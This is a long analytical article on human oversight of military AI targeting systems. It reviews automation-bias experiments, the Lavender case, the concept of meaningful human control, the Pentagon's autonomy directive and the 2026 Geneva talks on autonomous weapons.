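Officer cadets did much better on a task that let them check the answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds per image to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. An adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave an answer that was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change theirs.

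The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, from a 2022 survey of nine countries. In the easier rounds, where all the distinguishing features were at least partly visible, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. These percentages include trials with correct advice, where this mistake was impossible. For trials where the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model predicts rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

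This is encouraging evidence that some people can resist a machine's bad advice, but it doesn't show that training was the reason. The cadets were already better at the task, with 77% of practice answers correct compared with 52%, and they knew more about AI. Their advantage in resisting bad advice remained after the researchers adjusted for both, but to isolate the effect of training, the researchers would have had to compare similar cadets with and without it.

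The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the cadets were relying on a label unrelated to accuracy, although the researchers interpret the difference as well-calibrated trust. A soldier could make the same mistake by trusting a detection model because it passed its tests, when engineers have retrained it since.

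People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice from software, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The West Point study reports that this happened in 44% of trials for cadets and 45% for the public, but the true rates are probably lower. The researchers counted advice as followed only if a person switched to it, and the 516 cadet trials they analysed are close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The cadet figure therefore seems to include trials in which cadets were right at first, received advice that matched their answer and kept it.

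*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey of 9,000 adults in which automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, where people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. A short course on AI could therefore leave operators more trusting of the software than before, unless it also taught them how the software fails.

Professional experience reduces the bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In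 aviation, Mosier and colleagues (1998) even found that experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss a problem when the automation gave no warning. The West Point researchers could not measure such misses, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

Competence also varies during a shift. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people who had to detect undersea threats with and without software that highlighted possible targets. The software did not improve their performance at times of day when they were alert. When they were tired, their performance held up with the software, but they became more confident in their false alarms. An army that asked operators how sure they were before approving an attack would get less reliable answers at the end of the night.

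Advice can also influence whether people think an attack justifies the deaths it would cause. For *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work with a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 cadets (48%) changed their answer. The share was almost the same for robot and human advisers. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again.

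The cadets' changed answers suggest that an operator's judgement about acceptable harm may depend on what the system recommended last. But every cadet received advice, so there was no comparison group to show how many would have changed their answer anyway, and changing one's mind after hearing a reason isn't necessarily a mistake. A screen that displays a target's military value but not the people nearby could influence an operator's judgement even if everything it showed were true.

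None of these experiments reproduces the job of approving attacks by a team of robots. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on people's reliance on AI, found that about half the studies it covered acknowledged the limits of testing laypeople on unfamiliar tasks, and a third used simulated AI. The percentages above can't predict how often a trained operator would approve a wrong target, but they make it unsafe to assume that the operator will catch most of the software's errors.

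### Time to look and freedom to refuse

An operator who spent ten seconds on each of the 67 alerts in the example would need about 11 minutes in total. At a minute each, reviewing them would take more than an hour. That might be acceptable if the alerts arrived steadily during a long search, but they may come in bursts, and the operator may also have other vehicles to supervise.

*Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a fighter pilot choosing during combat from a list of targets that a drone's software produces. If the list includes a mislabelled civilian aircraft, the pilot could miss the error in the rush. The soldiers in the Army's two-week simulation reported a stable workload, according to Military Times, but a person can feel unhurried and still look at each picture too briefly.

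In the best-known recent case, Israel used a system called Lavender to generate lists of suspected combatants in Gaza. Scholars disagree about what happened. Jovchevski and colleagues cite evidence that analysts sometimes approved each name after only a few seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds are probably wrong, and attribute the system's use to the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. On either account, people above the analysts made the most important decisions by setting the pace or the acceptable risk of error.

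Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors made without reasonable time for checking are wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not automation bias. Training the operator would not correct these errors, so the commander would have to reduce the number of alerts, add people or accept fewer attacks.

Whether an operator refuses a request also depends on the commander. In the example, the operator who rejects 80% of false alerts has to refuse about 40 of the 67 requests, or 60%. Commanders may not welcome an operator who refuses most requests, especially if each refusal leaves a robot waiting. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army's own procedures could also require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. In that case, the operator's excessive trust would come from following orders, not from a bias that could be corrected.

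The rate at which operators refuse attacks would therefore be useful evidence. If they approve nearly everything, either the software is excellent or they are not judging its alerts. An inspector could find out which by inserting known false alerts into training runs. The demonstrations' organisers have published no refusal rates.

### What meaningful human control requires

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an influential definition of meaningful human control in 2018. They started from a theory of moral responsibility in which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that the person can recognise as their own. They adapted this theory to machines as two conditions, tracking and tracing.

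Tracking means that the whole system, including the people and procedures around the machine, responds to the moral reasons of those who design and use it and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. One way to test this is to change a fact that should matter and see whether the outcome changes. For example, the attack should stop if a child walks up to the truck. If the child is outside the cropped image and the attack goes ahead, the system has failed to track the child's presence, even though a person approved the shot and would have refused had they seen the child.

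Tracing means that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person involved in the design or use of the system. That person must understand what the system can do, what its effects may be, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. An operator who doesn't know that 49 of every 67 alerts are false does not understand the system well enough. The engineer who set the detection threshold may know this but not know where the army will use the robot. Unless a commander knows both facts and accepts responsibility for the attack, tracing fails, even though the name of the person who pressed the button is on record.

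Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot, and a system in which someone does could still fail both. The definition is less helpful for deciding how much control is enough. The careful operator in the example makes the system respond to four out of five false alerts, and the conditions set no threshold for judging whether that is acceptable. Jovchevski and colleagues still offer a reason to keep a person's judgement in the process. They argue that people who make high-stakes decisions have a duty to exercise their own judgement, and that someone who defers to a machine against the evidence fails in that duty even if the machine turns out to be right.

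### Approval, area authorisation and veto

Armies can place the human decision at different points. An operator may approve each shot, a commander may authorise attacks on a class of target in a given area for a limited time, or the machine may go ahead with an attack unless someone vetoes it.

| Arrangement | What the person judges | If nobody responds | Tracking depends on | Tracing depends on |
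|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each shot | One detected object | No attack | What the operator can see, and whether the scene can change before impact | Whether the operator knows the software's error rate and is free to refuse |
| Authorisation of a target class in an area | The type of target, the place and the time limit | Attacks continue until the limit | Whether the area stays as the commander expected, and how well the software recognises the class | Whether the commander knows how the software performs in that kind of place |
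| Veto | Whatever the operator notices in time | The attack goes ahead | Whether the warning arrives early enough for the operator to examine it | Whether the operator had a fair chance to intervene, or someone else accepted the risk that they wouldn't |

The difference between approval and veto is greatest when the operator falls behind. In the example, suppose the careful operator has time to examine only half of the 67 alerts. If the operator must approve each shot, the robots make about 13 attacks, 5 of them wrong. If the operator can only veto shots, every unexamined alert leads to an attack, so the robots make about 47 attacks, 29 of them wrong. The operator has the same skill and sees the same pictures in both cases.

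Area authorisation looks even worse, since the robots would attack all 67 flagged objects and be wrong 49 times. But a commander can reduce the errors by choosing a less crowded area. With the same 20 targets and only 50 other objects, the software would raise 18 true alerts and between two and three false ones, so about 12% of attacks would be wrong, compared with 36% when an operator approves each shot in the crowded area. If an operator also approved each shot in the emptier area, about 3% of attacks would be wrong.

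A human decision made well before an attack can therefore provide more protection than one made at the last second, if the commander knows the place and it doesn't change. Open sea or a minefield under observation may meet those conditions for an hour. A village probably won't, because people come home, flee or take shelter. The type of target matters too. A soldier who switches on an anti-drone gun for ten minutes, knowing that no friendly drones will fly there, has considered the main risk in advance.

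A test by Scout AI in central California shows how broad an advance authorisation can be. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes how someone entered a command into the company's software, and a large AI model planned the mission and passed instructions to smaller models on a ground vehicle and its drones. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and launched the drones, one of which blew up an unarmed truck. No one intervened after the command was entered. The person who gave it could reasonably foresee the result, because the test took place on a closed range with one truck. On a public road, the same command would leave the software to select which truck to attack, and that person would have little idea what they had authorised.

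To make approval more thoughtful, Holbrook and colleagues suggest having people think for a set period before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Buçinca and colleagues reduced overtrust with similar methods in a healthy meal-planning task. These methods are hard to apply to the Fort Knox procedure because the operator sees an object only if the software has flagged it, so the cropped image is already a recommendation. The system could mix in unflagged objects and have the operator classify each picture before seeing the software's label. The operator's judgements would then be more independent, but there would be many more pictures to examine.

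### Would soldiers do better without the software?

Supporters of these systems can reply that soldiers also make terrible mistakes without software, often when frightened, tired or under fire. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's computer had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress, so more trust in the machine would have saved those lives.

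Even a high error rate does not therefore prove that having a person approve a machine's detections is worse than the alternative. Holbrook's participants were wrong in 28% and 35% of cases before they had any input from the robot. A robot's operator two kilometres away can also wait for a clearer view without risking their life, whereas a soldier on the spot who waits may get shot.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes a non-military experiment in which people classified patterns of dark and light cells, with or without help from a simulated AI. On difficult patterns that the AI got wrong, people with its help made errors in 32% to 35% of cases, compared with 4% for people working alone. The 32% was for people whom the researchers had warned about AI errors, so the warning hardly helped at this stage. On equally difficult patterns that the AI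 got right, people with help made errors in 3% to 5% of cases, compared with 13% for people working alone. At those rates, the help reduces errors overall on difficult patterns as long as the AI gets fewer than about one in four of them wrong.

To settle the question for robot teams, researchers would have to assign trained soldiers at random to different ways of judging the same scenes:

- soldiers who search the full video without detection software
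- soldiers who approve or reject the software's detections
- soldiers who record their own judgement before seeing the software's
- the software alone, as a baseline

The scenes would need civilians, decoys and a realistic scarcity of targets, and the soldiers would need to be as tired and hurried as in combat. Researchers would count wrong attacks and missed targets, including targets the software never flagged. To reliably distinguish a 36% error rate from a 25% one, they would need about 270 approvals in each group. The careful operator in the example approves about 27 attacks per 1,000 objects, so each group would need to examine about 10,000 objects. The real number would be higher, because one soldier's decisions are not independent of one another.

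The researchers should also report the total number of wrong attacks, since robots may let an army attack far more often. A patrol that gets half of its four attacks wrong makes two mistakes, while a robot team that gets 36% of its 27 attacks wrong makes about ten, despite its lower error rate.

If soldiers made fewer wrong attacks in total with software than without it, the case for using the software would be strong. That result would not settle whether anyone had meaningful control, because there might still be nobody who understood the system well enough to answer for its mistakes. People who care mainly about the number of civilians killed would accept such a system, but more data on accuracy would be unlikely to persuade those who think a person must judge each decision to kill.

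## What do the demonstrations prove in the debate over delegating force?

No American policy or weapons treaty expressly requires a person to approve each attack. Governments spent much of 2026 arguing over whether to require this, while the Pentagon prepared to buy far more autonomous weapons. The demonstrations support three competing arguments: that robots can work by themselves and still wait for a person to approve an attack, that jamming and large numbers of robots will make such approval impractical, and that staged trials prove too little either way. How much each argument matters depends on the rules now in force.

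### What American policy requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary doesn't define this phrase, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for not clarifying wording that was already ambiguous in 2012.

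Other parts of the directive give the phrase some content:

- The controls must make clear to trained operators which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform.
- Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator.
- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to it.
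- The armed services must certify that operators have had the training to exercise judgement over the use of force.

None of this requires that a person approve each target, see a picture of it or have a minimum time to decide. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, makes the same point about the 2012 version and adds that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. Reviewers applying the 2023 version look for human judgement in planning an attack as well as in using the weapon. A commander who chose the type of target, the area and the time limit could therefore probably satisfy the directive without seeing an individual target.

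The definitions in DoDD 3000.09 determine which weapons get extra scrutiny. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A weapon is still semi-autonomous if software searches for, tracks and prioritises potential targets, times the shot and steers the missile, as long as a person selected the target.

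Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces field them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are several kinds of defensive weapon that attack objects rather than people. The table applies these rules to the American demonstrations, with assumptions where the organisers left out details.

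| Demonstration | Assumption | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Knox | The operator selected the target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Golden Shield | The weapon selected drones that threatened crewed vehicles, and a soldier could stop it | Supervised defence against objects | No |
| Sandhills turret | The turret selected drones that threatened uncrewed vehicles, and a soldier could stop it | Supervised defence against objects | No |
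| Grafenwöhr swarm | A soldier entered the target's coordinates | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Grafenwöhr swarm | The drones searched for a type of vehicle | Autonomous | Yes |

The demonstrations probably needed no approval for fielding, whatever the category, because the directive defines fielding as operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A successful demonstration therefore isn't evidence that senior officials have approved a weapon or even examined it.

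The directive also excludes unarmed platforms. If an unarmed drone's software identifies a truck and passes the target to a launcher, the rules cover the launcher but not the drone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain, including the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as a weapon system. This would fit mixed teams much better, because one machine often finds the target and another attacks it.

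It is hard to know how closely weapons projects follow the Pentagon's existing guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in the field, and four said their project's requirements didn't match the department's guidelines on responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and identifying risks shows that a team has looked for them. But the office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts by February.

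### A new directive, due in September

Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the text every year. The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can read. The Pentagon may have changed the policy without announcing it.

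The Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April without disclosing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine is the manual on how American forces choose what to attack. It describes current practice as human in the loop, and an expected shift to human on the loop, in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

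A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human "is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't contradict the manual, which describes a possible future rather than current practice. The word "critical" also leaves room for decisions without a human in the loop if the Pentagon considers them less important. In October, Army Under Secretary Mike Obadal discussed with Military Times why a human in the loop remains the default, which the Army can change.

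The administration has resisted outside attempts to make that default binding. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the AI company Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company had to allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, and the dispute went to court.

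### What governments agreed in Geneva

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Before the Review Conference of 16 to 20 November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but had not settled whether the rules would be legally binding.

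The conference didn't settle that either. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the members gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible.

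Supporters of a treaty had wanted much more. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. About 100 countries backed binding rules at the conference. Although Ukraine's army uses more armed robots than most, LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Ukraine was among them, either supporting a treaty or willing to accept one.

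The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports. Russia also raised so many procedural objections that the organisers had to cancel several formal meetings.

China's position is harder to classify. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, it proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It described these as lethal, free of human control for the whole mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn in ways that people don't expect. A weapon with a working off switch would fall outside that description. The news reports from Geneva don't name China among the opponents of binding rules.

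The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restricts the rest. It regretted the outcome in Geneva and reminded governments that 163 states had backed negotiations in an October vote of the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee. The Red Cross statement doesn't include the number of votes against or abstentions, and the full Assembly normally votes later in the year. In December 2025, the full Assembly had voted on a resolution about military AI in general. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 167 states in favour and 5 against, including the United States and Russia, although the resolution only called for informal discussions. China neither opposed it nor abstained.

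Under the Red Cross proposal, most of what the demonstrations delegated would remain legal. Robots could still drive themselves, search and share a map. A team like the one at Fort Knox could also attack, because a person selects the target. The proposal might allow a gun that shoots down drones by itself, within limits, but it would ban a ground robot that selects people to shoot. The American directive is also more lenient toward weapons that attack objects than toward those that attack people, but it would let senior officials approve such a robot.

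### Can robots work alone and still wait for approval?

Jason Gregory, the DARPA adviser, is the best advocate of the view that autonomy and human authorisation are compatible, because he can point to vehicles at Fort Knox that searched by themselves and waited for a person's approval before the simulated shot. His case holds only if software can find a target without deciding to attack it, the weapon stays locked until approval arrives, and the person makes a real decision before giving it.

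The test supports the first two, at least in simulation. One success is enough to show that something is possible, so anyone who believes robots that drive and search by themselves will inevitably attack by themselves has to explain why these didn't. The result also helps supporters of a treaty, since it suggests that an army could accept a ban on autonomous attack and keep most of the benefits of autonomous driving and search.

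One counterargument is that an army could later remove the approval step. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons can already act fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts how soldiers use them. If a robot's approval step is a software setting, the Army could remove it without visibly changing the vehicle. Under the 2023 directive, that change would need senior review unless an exemption or waiver applied.

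The third premise has the least support, because a cropped image may not show the operator enough to make a real decision. The Fort Knox accounts describe an approval but no refusal. Gregory's case would be stronger if the organisers had put a farm trailer under a net on the hill, let the software flag it, and published how often operators rejected it as a target and how long they took to decide. Figures for how long the vehicles waited for answers would also help, because an army under fire is more likely to keep an approval step that takes ten seconds than one that takes five minutes.

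### From one robot to an autonomous brigade

Dave Rowland, a retired colonel, and Brian Hester, a retired command sergeant major, make the clearest military case for wider delegation. Their analysis for the Modern War Institute at West Point appeared on 29 September 2026. As Military Times summarises it, soldiers would progress through four stages:

1. operating individual machines
2. supervising several machines
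3. coordinating mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles
4. commanding autonomous formations through mission command, the practice of giving subordinates an aim and letting them decide how to achieve it

They want robots to go ahead of the troops because constant surveillance and long-range weapons have made large formations easier to find and hit. These robots would locate the enemy, obstacles and usable routes. Others would jam, deceive, shoot down drones or carry supplies through exposed areas. A handful of robots wouldn't change how a brigade of several thousand soldiers fights, but a large number might, though only if most of them didn't need their own operator.

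This is a strong argument for delegating movement, detection and the division of tasks. It is much less clear what the fourth stage means for force. It could mean that software chooses whom to shoot within rules set from above, as human subordinates do under mission command. But a lieutenant who shoots the wrong people can explain the decision and stand trial for it, and software can't do either. The fourth stage could also mean that a commander gives a robot formation an aim and leaves the route and the division of tasks to software, while a person still judges every proposed attack. Military Times' summary doesn't specify which Rowland and Hester mean.

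They note that most ground robots in Ukraine are still remotely operated or have only limited autonomy. They want brigades to train with large numbers of robots at their home bases, find the failures there and refine their tactics before going to the Army's main training centres. Army researchers have similar doubts. Their study of autonomous scouting, cited by Military Times, found that trust, communications, shared understanding and mental load all needed more research.

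### Will numbers and jamming remove the person?

The second argument is that armies will have to stop judging individual attacks, which is a stronger claim than Rowland and Hester need. Its most authoritative source is the April targeting manual, which predicts that speed and adversaries' AI may require complete autonomy. The argument has three premises: there will be too many robots for people to check each attack, jamming will cut the robots off from the people who could, and an army that requires human approval will lose to one that doesn't.

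The first premise is weaker than it looks, because judging an attack takes far less time than steering a robot. If each of N robots raises r alerts an hour and a person needs t minutes to judge one, the number of people needed is:

people = N × r × t / 60

If 200 robots each send one alert an hour, and each alert takes a person one minute, they create 3.3 hours of work every hour, which four people could handle. At ten alerts an hour per robot, it would take 34 people, still a small part of a brigade. Even a million attacks a year, at a minute each, would take about 16,700 hours, or the work of eight full-time employees.

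The main difficulty is that alerts arrive together. If 100 of those 200 robots raise an alert in the same minute, four people will need 25 minutes to clear them. As with a lost radio link, the delay matters mainly when drones are attacking. The number of robots per person is therefore a good reason to delegate some air defence, which the American directive already exempts from senior review, but not attacks on people in general.

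Jamming is a better argument for delegating force, because extra staff can't approve requests that never reach them. Robots could still return or look for a signal instead of attacking without approval, but the demonstrations provide almost no evidence of how much that would harm the mission. None of the organisers has published a comparison of the same mission with and without human approval while an opponent jams the link.

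The third premise concerns the enemy, so no demonstration by one side can confirm it. The outcome in Geneva makes the premise harder to dismiss, because Russia is resisting binding rules and the manual cites adversaries' progress as a reason for complete autonomy. Supporters of a treaty can answer that a treaty is meant to prevent such a race. But inspectors would struggle to verify compliance. If the same vehicle can run with or without an approval step, they would have to examine its software, which its owner could change after they left.

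Accuracy also affects who wins a war. A robot that attacks faster but hits the wrong target more often wastes ammunition and may hit its own side. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said in 2026 that he could see a future in which AI determines the targets, according to AP. He added that people would need confidence that it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". The published results can't provide that confidence, because none of them show how often a robot selected the wrong target.

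### New commands and $50 billion

The Pentagon is already reorganising for the large numbers that Rowland and Hester describe. On 30 September, the day after their article appeared, Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, which is to create a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. The memo's two signatories wrote that if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

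On 1 October the Army ordered the creation of its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the order calls for faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, breaching systems, reconnaissance systems and mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles by fiscal year 2028. The order also lists "autonomous fires", which covers weapons such as rockets and artillery. This item bears most directly on human approval, but the article's summary of the order doesn't specify whether a person would select the targets.

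No demonstration by itself has come close to justifying the amount of money requested. Inside Government Contracts (2026) reports that the budget request for fiscal year 2027 included about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, roughly 240 times the $226 million the group had received before. On 14 October, at the Army's largest annual conference, Hegseth said the Pentagon was requesting about $50 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority. This may be largely the same money as the $54 billion, so adding the two figures could count it twice. According to Military Times, the Pentagon wants to go from thousands of autonomous weapons to millions.

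One Army decision suggests the opposite. In January the Army set up an Unmanned Assault Battalion in the 173rd Airborne Brigade to study drone and ground-robot warfare. GovCon Wire's *Army Drone Battalion to Refocus on Airborne Infantry Role* (2026) reports that by August the Army had decided to return the battalion to ordinary airborne infantry work after a major exercise in Germany. The experiment may have disappointed the Army, or the Army may have learned what it needed and the brigade wanted its infantry back. The Army hasn't published the battalion's findings, which would be more useful to Rowland and Hester's case than another range demonstration.

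### Which results do officials cite?

Published accounts of the official documents name none of the demonstrations. The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the new targeting doctrine drew on lessons from "exercises, wargames" and a forecast of future threats, but did not identify any. Vincent describes the memo of 30 November as a page of deadlines. National Law Review's summary of the Army order lists what the Army wants to buy but includes no test results. Hegseth's speech used the Battle of Agincourt in 1415 as its historical case, in which English longbows defeated a larger French army.

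Some of these documents are not public in full, so they may cite trials that the summaries leave out. Officials may also have read internal reports. But the best-documented demonstration, at Fort Knox, is unlikely to have influenced officials, because it took place on 15 October, two weeks after the Army ordered its new command and a day after Hegseth described the $50 billion request. Similarly, in July the Army picked four companies to build breaching prototypes, a month before soldiers tested autonomous breaching at Fort Bragg. It plans to assess the new capability in early 2027.

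Project Agincourt's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, promised in a letter of 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Their stated measures assess whether a system is worth buying. The accounts of the letter and of their later memo mention no measure of human oversight, such as wrong approvals or refused attacks.

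The organisation that wants the robots may also test them. A Senate bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems and give it authority over operational testing. The House had not adopted this provision when National Law Review described it. Combining the two jobs could speed up improvements, because the testers would work closely with the users, but it would also give the testers a reason to hope for good results.

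### Are staged trials worth anything as evidence?

The third argument is that the demonstrations show too little to support either side. It assumes that a robot's performance depends heavily on conditions, that the organisers chose easy conditions, and that they published mainly the successes. Its strongest support comes from the Pentagon's own directive, whose testing rules describe what good evidence would look like. The table compares some of the directive's requirements with the closest published evidence.

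| Requirement | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Works against an opponent who adapts | RACER vehicles scouted during a mock battle in November 2025 | Missions attempted, vehicles found or stuck |
| Resists interference | AUKUS scientists attacked the robots' radio links in 2023 | Links lost, and what the robots did next |
| Stops or asks if it can't complete an attack as intended | The lead vehicle at Fort Knox stopped to wait for orders | An approved attack that had to be called off |
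| Operators understand the system | Two commanders ran the OFFSET swarm | Operators who hadn't helped to build it |
| Testers recheck changed software | AUKUS teams tested models and retrained them during trials | The test that each new version had to pass |

A single successful run is weak evidence of reliability, because it is compatible with a wide range of success rates. Failures on a prepared range are much more informative. The OFFSET team repeatedly lost its radio network even though nobody was jamming it, so a similar network would probably do worse in combat. Anyone deciding how much to trust these systems should therefore give published failures more weight than published successes, and should be suspicious of a trial that reports no failures.

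The demonstrations prove too little to support either side. Data on wrong attacks is missing, but that does not show that robots would make more of them than soldiers do. Campaigners who object to any machine choosing to kill a person don't need this data to make their case, but a general who wants to delegate target selection does.

Supporters of the demonstrations can reply that no exercise will ever be realistic enough to satisfy a determined sceptic, and that an army eventually has to use the equipment. West and Strasiser seem to agree, since they list combat performance among their tests. Testing in combat is reasonable for a supply robot, because the main risk is losing the robot and its load. Testing a robot that selects targets this way would mean measuring its error rate while people nearby are exposed to its mistakes.

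Exercises could get much closer to combat before that. An opposing force could move freely and jam the links, actors could play civilians, and the organisers could publish every attempt. The directive already requires realistic testing before the armed forces field such a weapon, and senior officials must verify that it took place. In cases of urgent military need, however, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The testing would still be required, but those officials would not have to verify it.
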